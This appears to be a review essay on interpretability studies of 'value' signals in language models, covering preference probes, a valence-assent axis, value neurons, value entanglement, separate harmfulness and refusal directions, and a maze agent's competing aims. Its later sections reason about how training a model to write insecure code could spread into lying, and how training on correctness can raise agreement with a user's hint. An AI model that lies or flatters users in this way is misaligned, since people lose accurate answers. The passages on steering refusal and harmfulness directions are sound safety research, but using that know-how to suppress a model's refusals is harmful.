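Because fitted utilities can't show whether a language model computes an overall score, several groups have looked inside models for a *value direction*, a line in activation space that encodes some kind of goodness. Four of them reported such a signal between October 2025 and June 2026. They meant different things by goodness: how much a model prefers a task, whether it agrees with a statement, whether its current attempt is going well, and whether its answer will be correct.

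### How much a model prefers a task

Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, offered Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B pairs of tasks and recorded which one each model chose to do. The 6,000 tasks included real users' requests to a chatbot, competition mathematics and harmful requests. The researchers fitted a utility to each task, then showed the model one task at a time and trained a linear probe to predict the utility from the activations at the end of the prompt. They call the probe's list of weights the *preference vector*. On tasks the probe had not seen, its predictions correlated with the fitted utilities at 0.87 in Gemma and 0.94 in Qwen. When they left a whole topic, such as coding or fiction, out of training, the correlations on that topic's tasks were 0.83 in Gemma and 0.87 in Qwen.

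A probe could do this well just by recognizing what a task is about. To check, the researchers trained a second probe on the output of a text encoder, a separate network that represents a text's content as numbers. This probe predicted the utilities less well in both models. They also kept the tasks fixed and changed what the model liked. When a prompt began "you adore cheese" or "you hate cheese", the first probe's scores for cheese tasks shifted in step with the model's choices, with a correlation of about 0.95. In another test, they changed one sentence of a ten-sentence biography so that the character loved or hated a particular activity. Of 50 tasks, the one matching that activity showed the largest shift in 36 of 40 comparisons in Gemma and 26 of 28 in Qwen.

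One test used an "evil" persona, a prompt that told the model to play a character who enjoys cruelty. Gilg and colleagues took 500 harmful requests and wrote a harmless version of each on the same topic. They supplied a compliant answer to each request and recorded the probe's score at the end of the answer. The table shows the average score in Gemma for the harmful requests minus the average for the harmless ones.

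| Probe | Default assistant | Evil persona |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma's activations | −4.52 | +1.15 |
| Text encoder | −3.23 | −1.01 |

The evil persona reversed the ranking given by Gemma's probe but not the one given by the text encoder's, so the wording of the conversation doesn't easily explain the reversal. A control persona that claimed to have feelings but didn't like harm shrank the gap without reversing it. However, the reversal was clear only in Gemma, and only at the end of the answer. In Qwen, and at the end of the request in both models, the evil persona moved the gap towards zero without changing its sign.

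To test whether the direction affects choices, the researchers added it to the tokens of one task and subtracted it from the tokens of the other while Gemma chose between them. As the strength went from −6% to +6% of the activations' average size, the chance that Gemma picked the steered task rose from about 1% to about 99%. Steering only one of the two tasks produced about half that change. The effect held even when one task was harmful and the other harmless, and a random direction of the same size had no effect. The researchers chose the 6% limit after seeing the results, so the exact endpoints are exploratory, but an effect this large hardly depends on that choice.

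In a small pilot with ten pairs of tasks, steering moved Qwen's choices by at most 6 percentage points, compared with 94 for Gemma, even though Qwen's probe was more accurate. Stronger steering didn't increase the effect much. A direction can therefore predict a model's preferences very well but give researchers almost no control over its choices.

Even Gemma doesn't depend on the preference vector to make choices. When Gilg and colleagues removed the vector from the activations, 98% to 99% of choices stayed the same, including at the layer where steering worked best. Oddly, removing a random direction changed more choices, which they attribute to damage to other directions that the model uses. They also repeatedly removed the direction a probe had found and trained a new probe on what was left. The later probes still predicted utilities on familiar topics but failed on new ones, so the original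 direction stands out for how well it generalizes.

By the time Gemma starts to answer, it has stored a position in the list, along with other information. The researchers copied activations from the end of one prompt into the end of another that listed the same two tasks in the opposite order. This flipped about 84% of choices in one set of tests. When the second prompt contained two unrelated tasks, the copied activations still flipped about 31% of choices, which suggests that they partly encode an instruction such as "take the second one".

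### One vector for several personas

A model that plays different characters might have a separate set of preferences for each, or it might reuse one representation of "good" and change what counts as good. Gilg and colleagues compared the default assistant with six personas, including a mathematician, a slacker and the evil character. The evil character's utilities correlated with the assistant's at −0.15, so a probe that only predicted what the assistant would like should have about that correlation with the evil character's utilities. The probe trained on the assistant had a correlation of 0.24. Probes beat the corresponding baseline in all 42 combinations of training on one persona and testing on another.

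The transfer is far from complete. A correlation of 0.24 is low, and in tests across pairs of non-default personas, the probe's predictions correlated more strongly with the preferences of the persona it had trained on (0.67 on average) than with those of the persona it was reading (0.43). Steering transferred better. The assistant's vector moved the six personas' choices from about 5% to about 95% on average. It could also make the evil character pick a helpful task, which is evidence against the idea that the vector only strengthens obedience to the persona prompt.

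All of these personas came from prompts. When the researchers fine-tuned Qwen to be sadistic, the assistant's probe correlated with the sadist's utilities at −0.10, and the sadist's probe correlated with the assistant's utilities at 0.05. Fine-tuning may create new preference representations instead of reusing the old ones. The choice of Qwen may also matter, since steering had failed in that model too. In a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, a probe trained on the default assistant did transfer to characters that other researchers had created by fine-tuning.

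### One axis for "good" and "true"

In *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, Lu, Song and Wang (2025) tested Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on opinions instead of tasks. They gave it 175 statements, such as "Abortion should be a legal option", and had it answer A for support or B for oppose, or give a rating from 0 to 9. They then used principal component analysis to find the line along which the activations at the last token before the answer were most spread out. At the layer they chose, this line accounted for 26% of the variation, and position along it correlated with the model's decision at 0.89.

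Steering along the line also made the model rate news headlines as more positive or more negative. It pushed the model towards the positive word in pairs such as "correct" and "incorrect", but had no significant effect on neutral pairs such as "apple" and "banana". Lu and colleagues then asked the model whether claims such as "'a' comes before 'b' in alphabetical order" were right or wrong, and found the main line of variation for those answers. The claims' positions along this "truth" line correlated at 0.995 with their positions along the opinion line. The researchers concluded that the model represents what is good and what is true on one dimension, which they named the *valence-assent axis*.

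The figure of 0.995 overstates how close the two directions are. Suppose three activations are (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3). The directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) are perpendicular, yet both give readings of 1, 2 and 3 because the activations vary along both at once. When Lu and colleagues compared the two directions themselves, the correlation was 0.64, which corresponds to an angle of about 50 degrees. The directions overlap far more than they would by chance in a space with thousands of dimensions, but they aren't the same. Across the eight models tested, this correlation ranged from 0.38 to 0.80.

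The shared format of the questions could explain much of this overlap. Every task asked the model to accept or reject something, and the researchers read its activations just before it replied. Because they had also balanced the statements so that about half drew support, the activations probably differed most by the answer the model was about to give. The answer symbols can't explain the overlap, since the model used A and B in one task, M and N in another, and digits or words elsewhere. But in every task, one end of the scale meant support, approval or agreement.

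Researchers could separate truth from agreement by asking the model whether a claim is wrong. For "'a' comes before 'b'", the claim is true but the reply should be no. The reading on a truth axis would stay the same as under the original question, while the reading on an axis for affirmative replies would flip. Lu and colleagues don't list any reversed prompts. To separate truth from goodness, researchers could use unpleasant facts. "Smoking causes cancer" is true and describes something bad. If truth and goodness share an axis, the sentence should score lower than an equally certain fact about something pleasant, even when the model only has to judge whether it's true.

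Some of the results suggest that the axis tracks agreement rather than truth. In the alphabet task, scores along the axis predicted the model's own answers better than the correct answers in seven of the eight models. Gemma-2-9B was right only 51% of the time, barely better than guessing, yet the axis separated its two kinds of answer perfectly. The word pairs are the best evidence for something beyond agreement, because a choice between "kind" and "cruel" contains no claim to accept. But the list also included pairs such as "true" and "false" or "support" and "oppose", which are words for accepting and rejecting, so separate results for the moral words would be more informative.

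Steering along the axis changes a model's reasoning as well as its final answer. When the researchers had models write out their reasoning before answering and steered them towards the wrong answer, the models often gave false reasons for it, for example that "ice" comes before "house" because i comes before h. In open-ended answers about controversial claims, steering shifted both the arguments and the conclusion. These results fit the idea that the axis represents whether the model will endorse a claim, and that the model then defends the claims it endorses.

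### Whether the current attempt is going well

Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026), in *The Value Axis*, looked in Qwen3-8B for a signal of whether the model's current approach is likely to succeed, a counterpart to the value of a state in reinforcement learning. They used 300 artificial conversations about a guessing game in which the player rewrites paragraphs to satisfy a hidden rule, such as "include a dash", and receives only +1 or −1 after each attempt. A player that has found the rule might write "I just ate a sandwich – and I absolutely loved it". To compute the *value axis*, the researchers averaged the activations after the dash, when success was assured, and subtracted the average before it, repeating this over all the conversations.

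The axis separated tokens before and after the crucial point with a score above 0.95, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, on 25 rules that the researchers hadn't used to build it. Tokens after the crucial point always come later in the paragraph, so position alone could produce part of that score, but it can't explain the results in other settings. The researchers gave Qwen 455 competition mathematics problems and then asked whether it thought its answer was correct. Activations lay further along the axis when Qwen replied yes. The pattern reversed when they asked whether the answer was *incorrect*, so the axis tracks confidence in the answer rather than agreement with the question. The work on the valence-assent axis lacks this control.

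The value along the axis also dropped just before Qwen wrote "Wait" or "Actually" and changed course. In programming problems, correct solutions usually scored higher than corrupted ones, although the difference was clearer for shuffled lines than for subtle bugs. As expected, steering activations towards high value made Qwen more confident and less likely to backtrack or write comments in its code. Steering towards low value produced more doubt and longer explanations. As before, reversing the question about correctness reversed the effect.

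Jiang and colleagues then tested whether training could change what the model values. They trained 50 copies of Qwen, each to favour one arbitrary word, such as "keyboard", using direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. On average, the copies picked their word 27% of the time before training and 88% afterwards. The favoured word had the highest reading on the value axis in 21% of trials before training and 36% afterwards. Even after training, some other word had the highest reading in most trials, although the copies nearly always picked their favourite, so the axis can't be what they used to compare the words.

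The training had a side effect on how the copies wrote code. The researchers asked 20 of the copies to solve programming problems and to use a given word in the names of functions and variables. When the word was the copy's favourite, the code had fewer lines, comments and type hints (notes on what kind of data a variable holds). Other words left the code much the same, and copies trained to avoid a word wrote longer code when they had to use it. These changes match those from steering along the value axis, even though a preference for "keyboard" is irrelevant to whether a program works.

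Steering an option upward along the value axis in the prompt did not make the model pick it more often, although it should have if the axis measured how desirable an option is. In the untrained model, the selection rate was highest, at about 38%, with almost no steering, and it fell with steering in either direction. The researchers then built a second direction, the *boundary axis*, from the same conversations by comparing the first paragraph after the player had received a +1 for the right rule with the paragraph that earned it. Steering an option along this axis raised its selection rate from 37.7% to 44.1%. Training the model on a favourite word also raised the word's reading on the boundary axis in the prompt, whereas its reading on the value axis changed only in the model's own reply.

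Jiang and colleagues suggest that the boundary axis tracks how good something is, meaning how likely it is to win approval, while the value axis tracks the model's confidence in what it is doing. The boundary effect is modest and comes from ten words in one small model, but it shows that two signals in the same network that could both be called "value" can respond differently to the same intervention.

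### Neurons that predict a correct answer

Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, looked for individual neurons instead of a direction. They use "neuron" to mean one number in the list of activations at a given layer. They trained a small nonlinear network on the whole list to predict whether the language model's final answer would be correct, using temporal-difference errors to keep the predictions consistent from one token to the next. They then gradually removed the inputs with the smallest weights. The predictions stayed about as accurate with less than 1% of the inputs left, and they called these remaining inputs *value neurons*.

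At the end of a question, the value neurons only moderately predict whether the model will answer correctly. In about 67% of comparisons across four models and two sets of questions, a question the model went on to answer correctly scored higher than one it got wrong. Question length alone gave 62% on average, and it beat the value neurons in the smallest model. By the end of the answer, the figure for the neurons was mostly above 80%.

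The researchers also looked for *dopamine neurons*, which would signal prediction errors as dopamine neurons do in the brain. They split the model's answers into paragraphs and estimated the chance of success after each one by restarting the model from that point many times. A paragraph that raises the chance from 30% to 80% has an error of about +0.5. A probe trained on these errors kept its accuracy after similar pruning, but that accuracy was low. In one 7-billion-parameter model, the correlation between predicted and estimated errors averaged 0.28 across layers, even though the researchers tested only on errors larger than 0.3. Still, when the probe chose each next step from four candidates, three models solved an average of 72.3% of problems on the mathematics test MATH500, compared with 66.1% for a random choice and 67.3% for the best alternative method.

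Xu and colleagues set the top 1% of value neurons in a single layer of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to zero and found a large change in its accuracy on MATH500, which had been 75.2%.

| Layer | Value neurons | Random neurons | Neurons that predict the next token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37.0% | 77.0% | 76.4% |
| 3 | 13.6% | 73.4% | 76.8% |
| 4 | 29.4% | 73.8% | 77.4% |
| 5 | 1.2% | 74.4% | 75.2% |

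Xu and colleagues also silenced neurons that other methods single out as important or unusually active, which did less damage on average than silencing value neurons. In layer 2, silencing value neurons cut accuracy by 40 points on school mathematics and 16 points on science questions, but changed it by less than 4 points on two tests of factual recall. They take this as a sign that value neurons may be specific to reward.

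The damage doesn't show that these neurons matter because they estimate value. A model that lost only its estimate of how well it was doing should become badly calibrated, or give up too early or too late, but it's less obvious why it should lose the ability to do mathematics. Answer length could also explain the difference between the tests. Suppose silencing the neurons gives every token a 0.1% chance of derailing the answer. A five-token factual answer would stay on track 99.5% of the time, but a 500-token solution would do so only 61% of the time. Long reasoning would then suffer more than recall even if the neurons had nothing to do with reward.

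Xu and colleagues list two other confounds. Probes trained on different samples of the model's answers might select different neurons, and the selected neurons might overlap with those that have very large activations, which can disrupt a network for unrelated reasons. They call the interventions preliminary and write that value neurons "might be" necessary for reasoning. They also describe the names as an analogy based on computational role, since supervised probes selected the neurons and nobody has matched them to types of brain cell.

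### Whether the four signals are one

| Signal | What it tracks | What intervention changed |
|---|---|---|
| Preference vector | How much the model wants a task | Which task Gemma chose |
| Valence-assent axis | Whether the model will endorse something | Judgements and the arguments for them |
| Value axis | Whether the current attempt will succeed | Confidence, backtracking and comments in code |
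| Value neurons | Whether the final answer will be correct | Accuracy on reasoning problems |

There are hints that these directions overlap. The preference vector separates true statements from false ones quite well, although Gilg and colleagues trained it only on choices between tasks. Correct code tends to score higher on the value axis, and value neurons predict correct answers. Jiang and colleagues also point to a "functional welfare axis" that other researchers found in models trained by reinforcement learning. It affects backtracking and stated confidence much as Jiang's axis does.

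But these quantities often rise and fall together in ordinary text, so a probe for one would pick up the others even if the model represented them separately. Cases where they differ are more informative. For example, a model may expect to succeed easily at a harmful task it would rather not do, or it may be confident in a wrong answer. Gemma's favourite tasks included a comic story set in a television drama, whereas the value axis in Qwen3-8B was highest for narrow requests, such as extracting a figure from a document, and lower for open-ended ones. This suggests that what a model likes to do may differ from what it expects to do well, but the evidence is weak because the results come from two different models.

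Applying the preference vector to the tasks in the prompt changes which task Gemma picks. Steering with the boundary axis has a similar effect in Qwen3-8B, but steering with the value axis does not. These results also suggest that if anything in Qwen3-8B corresponds to the preference vector, it is more likely to be the boundary axis than the value axis.

None of the four studies shows that these signals are the same direction. Their main experiments used different models, and directions in different networks can't be compared directly because the coordinates of one have no counterpart in the other. A comparison within one model is feasible, since three of the groups have already worked with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Measuring the angles between the directions wouldn't be enough. The preference probes for Gemma's seven personas pointed in nearly unrelated directions, with an average cosine similarity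 of 0.09 (1 means identical), but they partly predicted one another's utilities. The "good" and "true" lines gave nearly identical readings even though their directions clearly differed. A better test would be to steer along each direction in turn and see whether the model's choices, agreement, confidence and accuracy all change together.

### Why a probe for utilities always finds one number

Even a perfect result from a preference probe wouldn't show that a model has a single scale of value. The fitted utility of a task is one number, so a linear probe that predicts it has one list of weights, which is one direction. The method would return a single direction even if the model had a hundred separate values.

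Suppose a model stores the usefulness u and the safety s of each option as two separate numbers, each 0, 1 or 2. It chooses lexicographically, comparing safety first and using usefulness only to break ties, so it never adds the two. A researcher can still fit its choices perfectly with the utility 0.3u + 0.7s. A linear probe trained on these utilities will return the direction (0.3, 0.7) and predict every choice, although nothing in the model computes that sum.

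Steering along the direction can change the model's choice just because the direction contains some safety, and this would seem to confirm the finding. Suppose option A is (2, 0) and option B is (0, 1), where the second number is safety. The model picks B because it's safer. If the researcher adds (0.3, 0.7) to A and subtracts it from B, they become (2.3, 0.7) and (−0.3, 0.3). A is now safer, so the model picks A.

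The same problem affects a test that seems to support a combined score. Gilg and colleagues gave their models conflicting tastes, such as a love of cheese and a dislike of mathematics, and then a mathematics problem about cheese. The shifts in the probe's scores correlated at 0.88 with the shifts in the models' choices. The models may have merged the two tastes into one number, or they may have kept separate values for cheese and mathematics, which the probe then added together.

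Training a probe on comparisons doesn't get round this. Kirin (2026), in *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States*, points out that a linear probe with weights w, trained on the difference between two replies' activations h(A) and h(B), computes

w·(h(A) − h(B)) = w·h(A) − w·h(B)

so it scores each reply and subtracts, even if the network represents only how the two compare. In a test on a small language model, a probe trained on differences picked the reply that a person had preferred 61.5% of the time, and one trained on single replies managed 60.8%. Kirin had earlier taken a much larger gap as evidence that the model stores preference as a comparison, but withdrew the claim after finding errors in the evaluation. Nonlinear networks can in principle tell the difference. One that read both replies together reached 65.6%, against 64.9% for one that scored them separately,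 which was too close to settle the question.

Nonlinear probes have the same limitation when their target is a single number. Xu and colleagues note that when an outcome is either right or wrong, one quantity can in principle summarize everything in the activations that helps to predict it. This is true however the model organizes the information. Each run of principal component analysis or a difference between averages also returns a single direction.

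A better test would change an option without changing its combined score, then check whether the model's choice changes. In the example, adding 3.5 to an option's usefulness and subtracting 1.5 from its safety leaves 0.3u + 0.7s unchanged. If option A is (2, 2), it becomes (5.5, 0.5) and its score stays at 2. A model that compared options by that score would still prefer A to a rival at (0, 1), whose score is 0.7. The safety-first model would switch to the rival, because 0.5 is less than 1. To run this test on a language model, researchers would first have to find separate directions for at least two things it values, then increase one and decrease the other by amounts that the preference probe predicts will cancel out. Gemma is the natural model to try first, since steering it already moves choices almost all the way from one option to the other.

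## Separate and entangled values inside networks

To raise one value inside a model while lowering another, researchers need a separate direction for each. Language models have such directions, but they often overlap. In *Value Entanglement*, Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) tested whether models keep moral, grammatical and economic value separate. People can easily recognize that a confession is grammatical even though the crime it describes is wrong. In a model with *value entanglement*, the representation of one kind of value distorts the representation of another.

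### Bad deeds in good grammar

The researchers took 17 actions, from donating a kidney to attacking a crowd, and wrote four versions of each with more and more grammatical errors. On a scale from −10 to 10, people rated "I donated my kidney to save a stranger's life" 8.9 for grammar and 9.1 for morality. They rated "I donating me kidney four save stranger lifes" −7.0 for grammar but 8.7 for morality. Separate groups rated the two qualities, with an average of 41 raters per sentence, and across all 68 sentences the ratings correlated at only 0.05. A second set of 68 sentences paired the same actions with objects at four price levels, such as a Casio or a Patek Philippe watch on a nurse's wrist.

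Cho and colleagues then asked 34 language models to rate the sentences for morality and grammar, and the objects for price. The table shows how the grammar and price ratings of some of these models correlated with morality and with the right answers.

| Model | Grammar ratings and morality | Grammar ratings and people's | Price ratings and morality | Price ratings and real prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
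| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.45 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.30 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.41 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.03 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.14 | 0.81 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 0.39 | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.15 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.04 | 0.95 | 0.34 | 0.54 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.07 | 0.96 | −0.03 | 0.92 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 0.09 | 0.96 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.07 | 0.96 | 0.03 | 0.95 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.06 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.94 |

Qwen2.5 7B rated the grammar of "I abandoned my children at a rest stop because they were being difficult" at −3.8, although the sentence has no grammatical errors. It gave 9.3 to a sentence about spending "my retirement saving" on clean water, which has a small error. People rated the grammar of the two sentences at 8.2 and 5.0, respectively.

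The distortion runs almost entirely from morality to grammar and price. In all 34 models, moral ratings correlated with people's at 0.91 or higher, and neither bad grammar nor a cheap watch had much effect on them. This counts against a single scale of goodness. If a model had only one number for how good a sentence is, grammatical errors would lower its moral ratings too, and its ratings for morality and grammar would rank the sentences in the same order. The pattern fits a strong moral signal that also affects other judgements. Gemma 3 4B comes closest to a single scale, since its price ratings follow morality closely and hardly reflect price.

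Entanglement varies widely between model families, and whether a model is open or closed doesn't explain the difference. GPT-OSS and Kimi K2.5 are open and show almost no entanglement, while GPT-3.5, an old closed model, had a correlation of 0.56 between its grammar ratings and morality. Across all the models, size doesn't predict entanglement, but within some families the price effect shrinks as models get larger. In the three sizes of Gemma 3, it falls from 0.89 to 0.34 to 0.14, while the grammar effect stays near 0.4. Cho and colleagues suspect that training methods matter more than size.

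### Misread questions and unpleasant scenes

Some models may have misunderstood the question about price. The prompt asked them to rate "the sentence in terms of the value of the purchasable good", so they could have judged the rest of the sentence too. When the researchers asked instead for the cost of buying the object, regardless of its moral or emotional connotations, the effect remained significant in only 5 of the 19 models that had shown it. OLMo's correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.01, but Gemma 3 4B's rose to 0.95.

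With step-by-step reasoning, the grammar effect was no longer significant in any of the 11 models that had shown a significant one, but the price effect remained significant in 4 of the 19. Worked examples in the prompt strengthened the grammar effect in 10 of the 11. Entanglement therefore occurs mostly in quick answers, and models can usually correct it by reasoning first.

The moral sentences also differed in how pleasant they were, so Cho and colleagues tested pleasantness separately, using morally neutral sentences about things like a hot bath or a decomposing rat. Pleasantness significantly affected grammar ratings in only one of the 11 models, but it affected price ratings in 8 of the 19. In Qwen2.5 7B, price followed pleasantness (0.85) even more closely than it had followed morality (0.73). The price results also lack a human baseline for entanglement, which the grammar results have,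 because the researchers took prices from retailers and did not ask people to estimate them.

### Flipping the moral direction

For each kind of value, the researchers computed a direction from the difference between average activations on two sets of examples, such as 48 very good deeds and 48 very bad ones. They then measured the test sentences along each direction. At one layer of Qwen2.5 7B, the moral and grammatical measurements correlated at 0.75, although the two qualities varied independently across the sentences. Moral content again shifted the grammatical measurements, while grammatical errors had no significant effect on the moral ones.

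The price readings are harder to reconcile with a general "good" direction. In an early layer of Qwen2.5 7B, they rose with the morality of the deeds described (0.37), but in a middle layer they fell with it (−0.80). Values that overlap inside a model can also stay separate in its answers. In Qwen3 32B, moral content shifted the grammar readings but had almost no effect on the model's grammar ratings.

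Base models, which have had no instruction training, also show overlapping readings. Cho and colleagues suggest that the overlap comes from ordinary language, where "good" can describe deeds, sentences and objects, and that later training reinforces it.

To test whether the moral direction affects other judgements, they changed the activations x at one layer at a time:

x′ = x − α(d·x)d

Here d is the direction, with length 1. Setting α to 1 is ordinary ablation, which had no reliable effect on moral ratings, so the researchers set α to 2. They call this "double ablation", but it reverses the moral reading instead of removing it. For example, if the direction is (1, 0), activations of (3, 4) become (−3, 4).

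After the reversal, the correlation between Qwen2.5 7B's moral ratings and people's fell from 0.92 to 0.68. Its grammar ratings became more accurate, and the correlation between its price ratings and real prices rose from 0.20 to as much as 0.55. Its ratings of animal size, the temperature of US states and how wet the weather was did not change. The moral direction therefore interferes with other judgements of value. Two other models showed the same pattern.

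The results also suggest that this direction holds only part of the moral signal. If it held all of it, reversing it should have made the correlation of 0.92 negative. Suppose a price rating equals the true price plus a moral signal m, half from this direction and half from elsewhere. Reversing the direction gives price + 0.5m − 0.5m, and the distortion disappears. If the whole signal came from the direction, reversing it would give price − m, which is as distorted as price + m. The improvement therefore probably comes from two copies cancelling out, which fits Cho and colleagues' suggestion that models store morality redundantly.

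### Probes for ten human values

Moral value may consist of several values that a model can distinguish. In *BACH-V*, Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes for ten such values, ranging from patriotism, equality and courage to satiety and rest, in six open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. For each value, they collected short explanations of sentences that were either about the value or unrelated to it. GPT-4o scored each word's relevance to the value from 0 to 6, and the probe learned to predict those scores from the model's activations.

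The original sentences about curiosity all contained the word "curiosity", so a probe might just detect the word. The researchers therefore also ran the probes on written reasoning about decisions and on stories that conveyed a value through events, such as children who find a diary in an attic and spend hours deciphering it. In all six models, texts about a value scored higher on the matching probe than on the other nine.

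A high probe score means that a text is relevant to a value, not that the model holds that value. An essay attacking patriotism would presumably score high on the patriotism probe. Steering gives better evidence that a direction affects the model's choices. When Zhang and colleagues added the equality direction to Qwen3-8B's activations, the model more often judged that an event involved equality, and more often chose the option that favoured equality. Subtracting the direction had the opposite effect.

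Steering did not change how models judged abstract passages about a value, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that abstract concepts act as stable anchors. A simpler explanation is that the models were already almost certain about those passages, so steering had little room to change their judgments. The researchers had removed such cases from the tests on events and choices. Each steering test also measured only the value being steered. To show that the ten values are separate in use, the researchers would have to, for example, raise curiosity and check that choices involving courage stay the same.

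### Judging harm and refusing

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, showed that a model's judgement that a request is harmful can be separated from its tendency to refuse. In a chat model's prompt, a few formatting tokens follow the user's instruction. Activations clustered by whether the request was harmful at the last token of the instruction, and by whether the model was about to refuse at the last formatting token. Harmless requests that the model wrongly refused clustered with other harmless requests at the earlier token and with refused requests at the later one.

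Zhao and colleagues derived a harmfulness direction from the earlier token and a refusal direction from the later one. Adding either direction to a harmless request made models refuse it, so refusals alone couldn't distinguish the two directions. They therefore added a question after the request, asking whether the request could cause harm, with "Certainly" and "No" as the possible answers. Steering along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction usually left it at "No".

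The change to "Certainly" is good evidence that the harmfulness direction affects the model's judgement, since a push towards refusing would not produce a yes. The unchanged "No" is weaker evidence. In a discussion under their forum post, also titled *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, the researchers explain that the refusal direction promotes words of refusal, including "No". The model would then answer "No" even if its judgement had changed. Rewording the question so that "No" means harmful would distinguish between the two explanations.

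This work separates an assessment from a response, which is different from separating two aims. But according to the post, harmfulness directions vary more across risk categories than refusal directions do, so several assessments may feed into one decision to refuse. Later safety research has taken up the distinction, and *HARC* (2026) extracts the harmfulness and refusal directions from the same two positions.

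### An agent that wants cheese and a corner

Two aims competing for one action are easier to see in a small reinforcement learning agent. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied a 3.5-million-parameter network that other researchers had trained to find cheese in mazes. The only reward was +10 for reaching the cheese, which was always in the top-right five-by-five area during training. When the cheese could be anywhere, the agent went to it in some mazes and headed for the top-right corner in others.

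Whether the agent went for the cheese or the corner depended on the maze. Mini and colleagues looked at about 5,000 mazes in which the paths to the two split. Always guessing "cheese" predicted the agent's choice 71.4% of the time, and a formula based on three distances predicted it 82.4% of the time. The agent was more likely to go for the cheese if it was close to the fork or close to the corner. Straight-line distance from the fork seemed to matter even after the researchers accounted for the number of steps, although the agent can't walk through walls. They infer that seeing cheese nearby activates the aim of getting it. These choices alone don't prove that the network has two aims, because a single score that gave points for both cheese and corner would also vary with distance.

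Halfway through the network, the activations form 128 grids, or *channels*, of 16 by 16 numbers, laid out like a map of the maze. The researchers inspected them and found 11 channels that were active where the cheese was. They replaced those channels' activations with ones recorded in a different maze. The agent's most likely move at the fork changed in 11% of cases when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes, and in 40% when it was in a different place. The channels carry the cheese's position and some other information that affects the route.

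When Mini and colleagues set just one of the 32,768 activations to a high value, the agent often went to the matching spot in the maze and ignored the real cheese. It was harder to steer the agent to spots far from the route to the corner. In mazes without cheese, the average probability of a step towards the chosen spot was 0.65 with an edit to one channel and 0.70 with edits to all 11. Placing real cheese at the spot worked better than either edit, so the network must also track cheese in ways the researchers hadn't found.

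They also built a vector for each aim. The cheese vector is the difference between the activations with and without cheese in the maze, and subtracting it made the agent much less likely to go for the cheese. The top-right vector comes from comparing a maze with a version whose path reaches further up into the corner, and adding it drew the agent there. Adding the cheese vector or subtracting the top-right vector had little effect. In an example maze, subtracting the cheese vector while adding the top-right vector produced both effects.

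A network trained on one scalar reward ended up with at least two aims that researchers could adjust separately. But the cheese channels encode where the cheese is, not how much the agent values it. Subtracting the cheese vector usually had the same effect as hiding the cheese, so it may have kept the agent from detecting the cheese without changing what it wanted.

### Testing for a shared value feature

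However many aims a network has, it must produce one score for each possible action. Suppose the maze agent goes left because the cheese adds 3 to its score for going left, while the corner adds only 2 to its score for going up. One set of connections might use the cheese's position to raise the score for going left, while another uses the corner's position to raise the score for going up. The two aims would then be combined only in the final scores. Alternatively, the network might first work out how good each route is overall, store that as a single feature, and use that feature to choose its move.

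To tell these designs apart, researchers would have to change one aim while holding the suspected shared feature fixed. Strengthening the aim alone isn't enough, because a stronger cheese signal favours going left in both designs. Suppose a language model rates an answer 3 for usefulness and 1 for safety, and the suspected feature reads 4. Raising usefulness to 5 should raise the feature to 6, but the researchers force it to stay at 4. If the model's choice doesn't change, usefulness affects the decision only through that feature; otherwise, it has another route. The feature is a shared value only if holding it fixed also blocks the effect of safety.

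The choice of layer matters because holding the final action scores fixed would stop every aim from affecting the action in any network. If holding a single feature fixed in a middle layer does the same, the model merges its values early. If no single feature does this before the final scores, the model probably keeps its values separate until it acts.

A successful block would be more informative than a failed one, because a model may represent the same thing in more than one place. The maze network had other ways of tracking cheese besides the 11 channels, and Qwen2.5 7B's moral ratings survived the reversal of its moral direction. If a model keeps a second copy of a shared feature, its choice will still change when researchers hold the first copy fixed, even though the aims have merged. Gilg and colleagues removed Gemma's preference vector with almost no effect on the model's choices,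 which means either that Gemma's aims can affect its decisions without passing through one value feature or that the model has another copy of that feature.

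## Whether a shared value scale spreads training errors

If a model keeps several values on one direction, a mistake in training one of them could damage the others. The argument has four steps:

1. The model uses one direction to represent how good options are in several respects, such as honesty and security.
2. Faulty training about one of these values changes how the model uses that direction.
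3. Decisions about the other values depend on the same direction.
4. Those decisions therefore change too, although the training data never covered them.

The second step is the weakest. Suppose a coding assistant scores secure code and honest replies at 3, scores insecure code and lies at −3, and picks whichever option scores higher. Its developers then accidentally train it to write insecure code. It could learn to pick the lower-scoring option, which would make it start lying as well. Or it could learn to score insecure code at 5 and stay honest. Both changes fit the training data and keep a single scale, so a shared scale allows an error to spread but doesn't guarantee that it will.

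An assistant with separate scores for security and honesty would have to learn two reversals, and training on code gives it a reason to learn only one. The two designs lead to different predictions:

| Test | One shared direction | Separate values |
|---|---|---|
| Train on one value | Many values change together | Mainly that value changes |
| Block the direction during training | Prevents all the changes | Prevents only one of them |
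| Steer along the direction | Shifts many values | Shifts one value |

Broad changes alone don't prove that values share a direction, because traits can also spread through correlations. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, show that when a trait depends only on the prompt and the answer, each training step changes its average level by

Cov(ω, s)

Here s measures how strongly an answer shows the trait, ω is the answer's probability after the step divided by its probability before, and Cov is their covariance. Suppose a model gives ten answers, each with probability 0.10. Five are correct. Four of the correct answers and one of the wrong answers agree with a hint from the user. If training on correctness raises the probability of each correct answer to 0.14 and lowers that of each wrong answer to 0.06, agreement with the hint rises from 50% to 62%, even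 though training rewarded only correctness.

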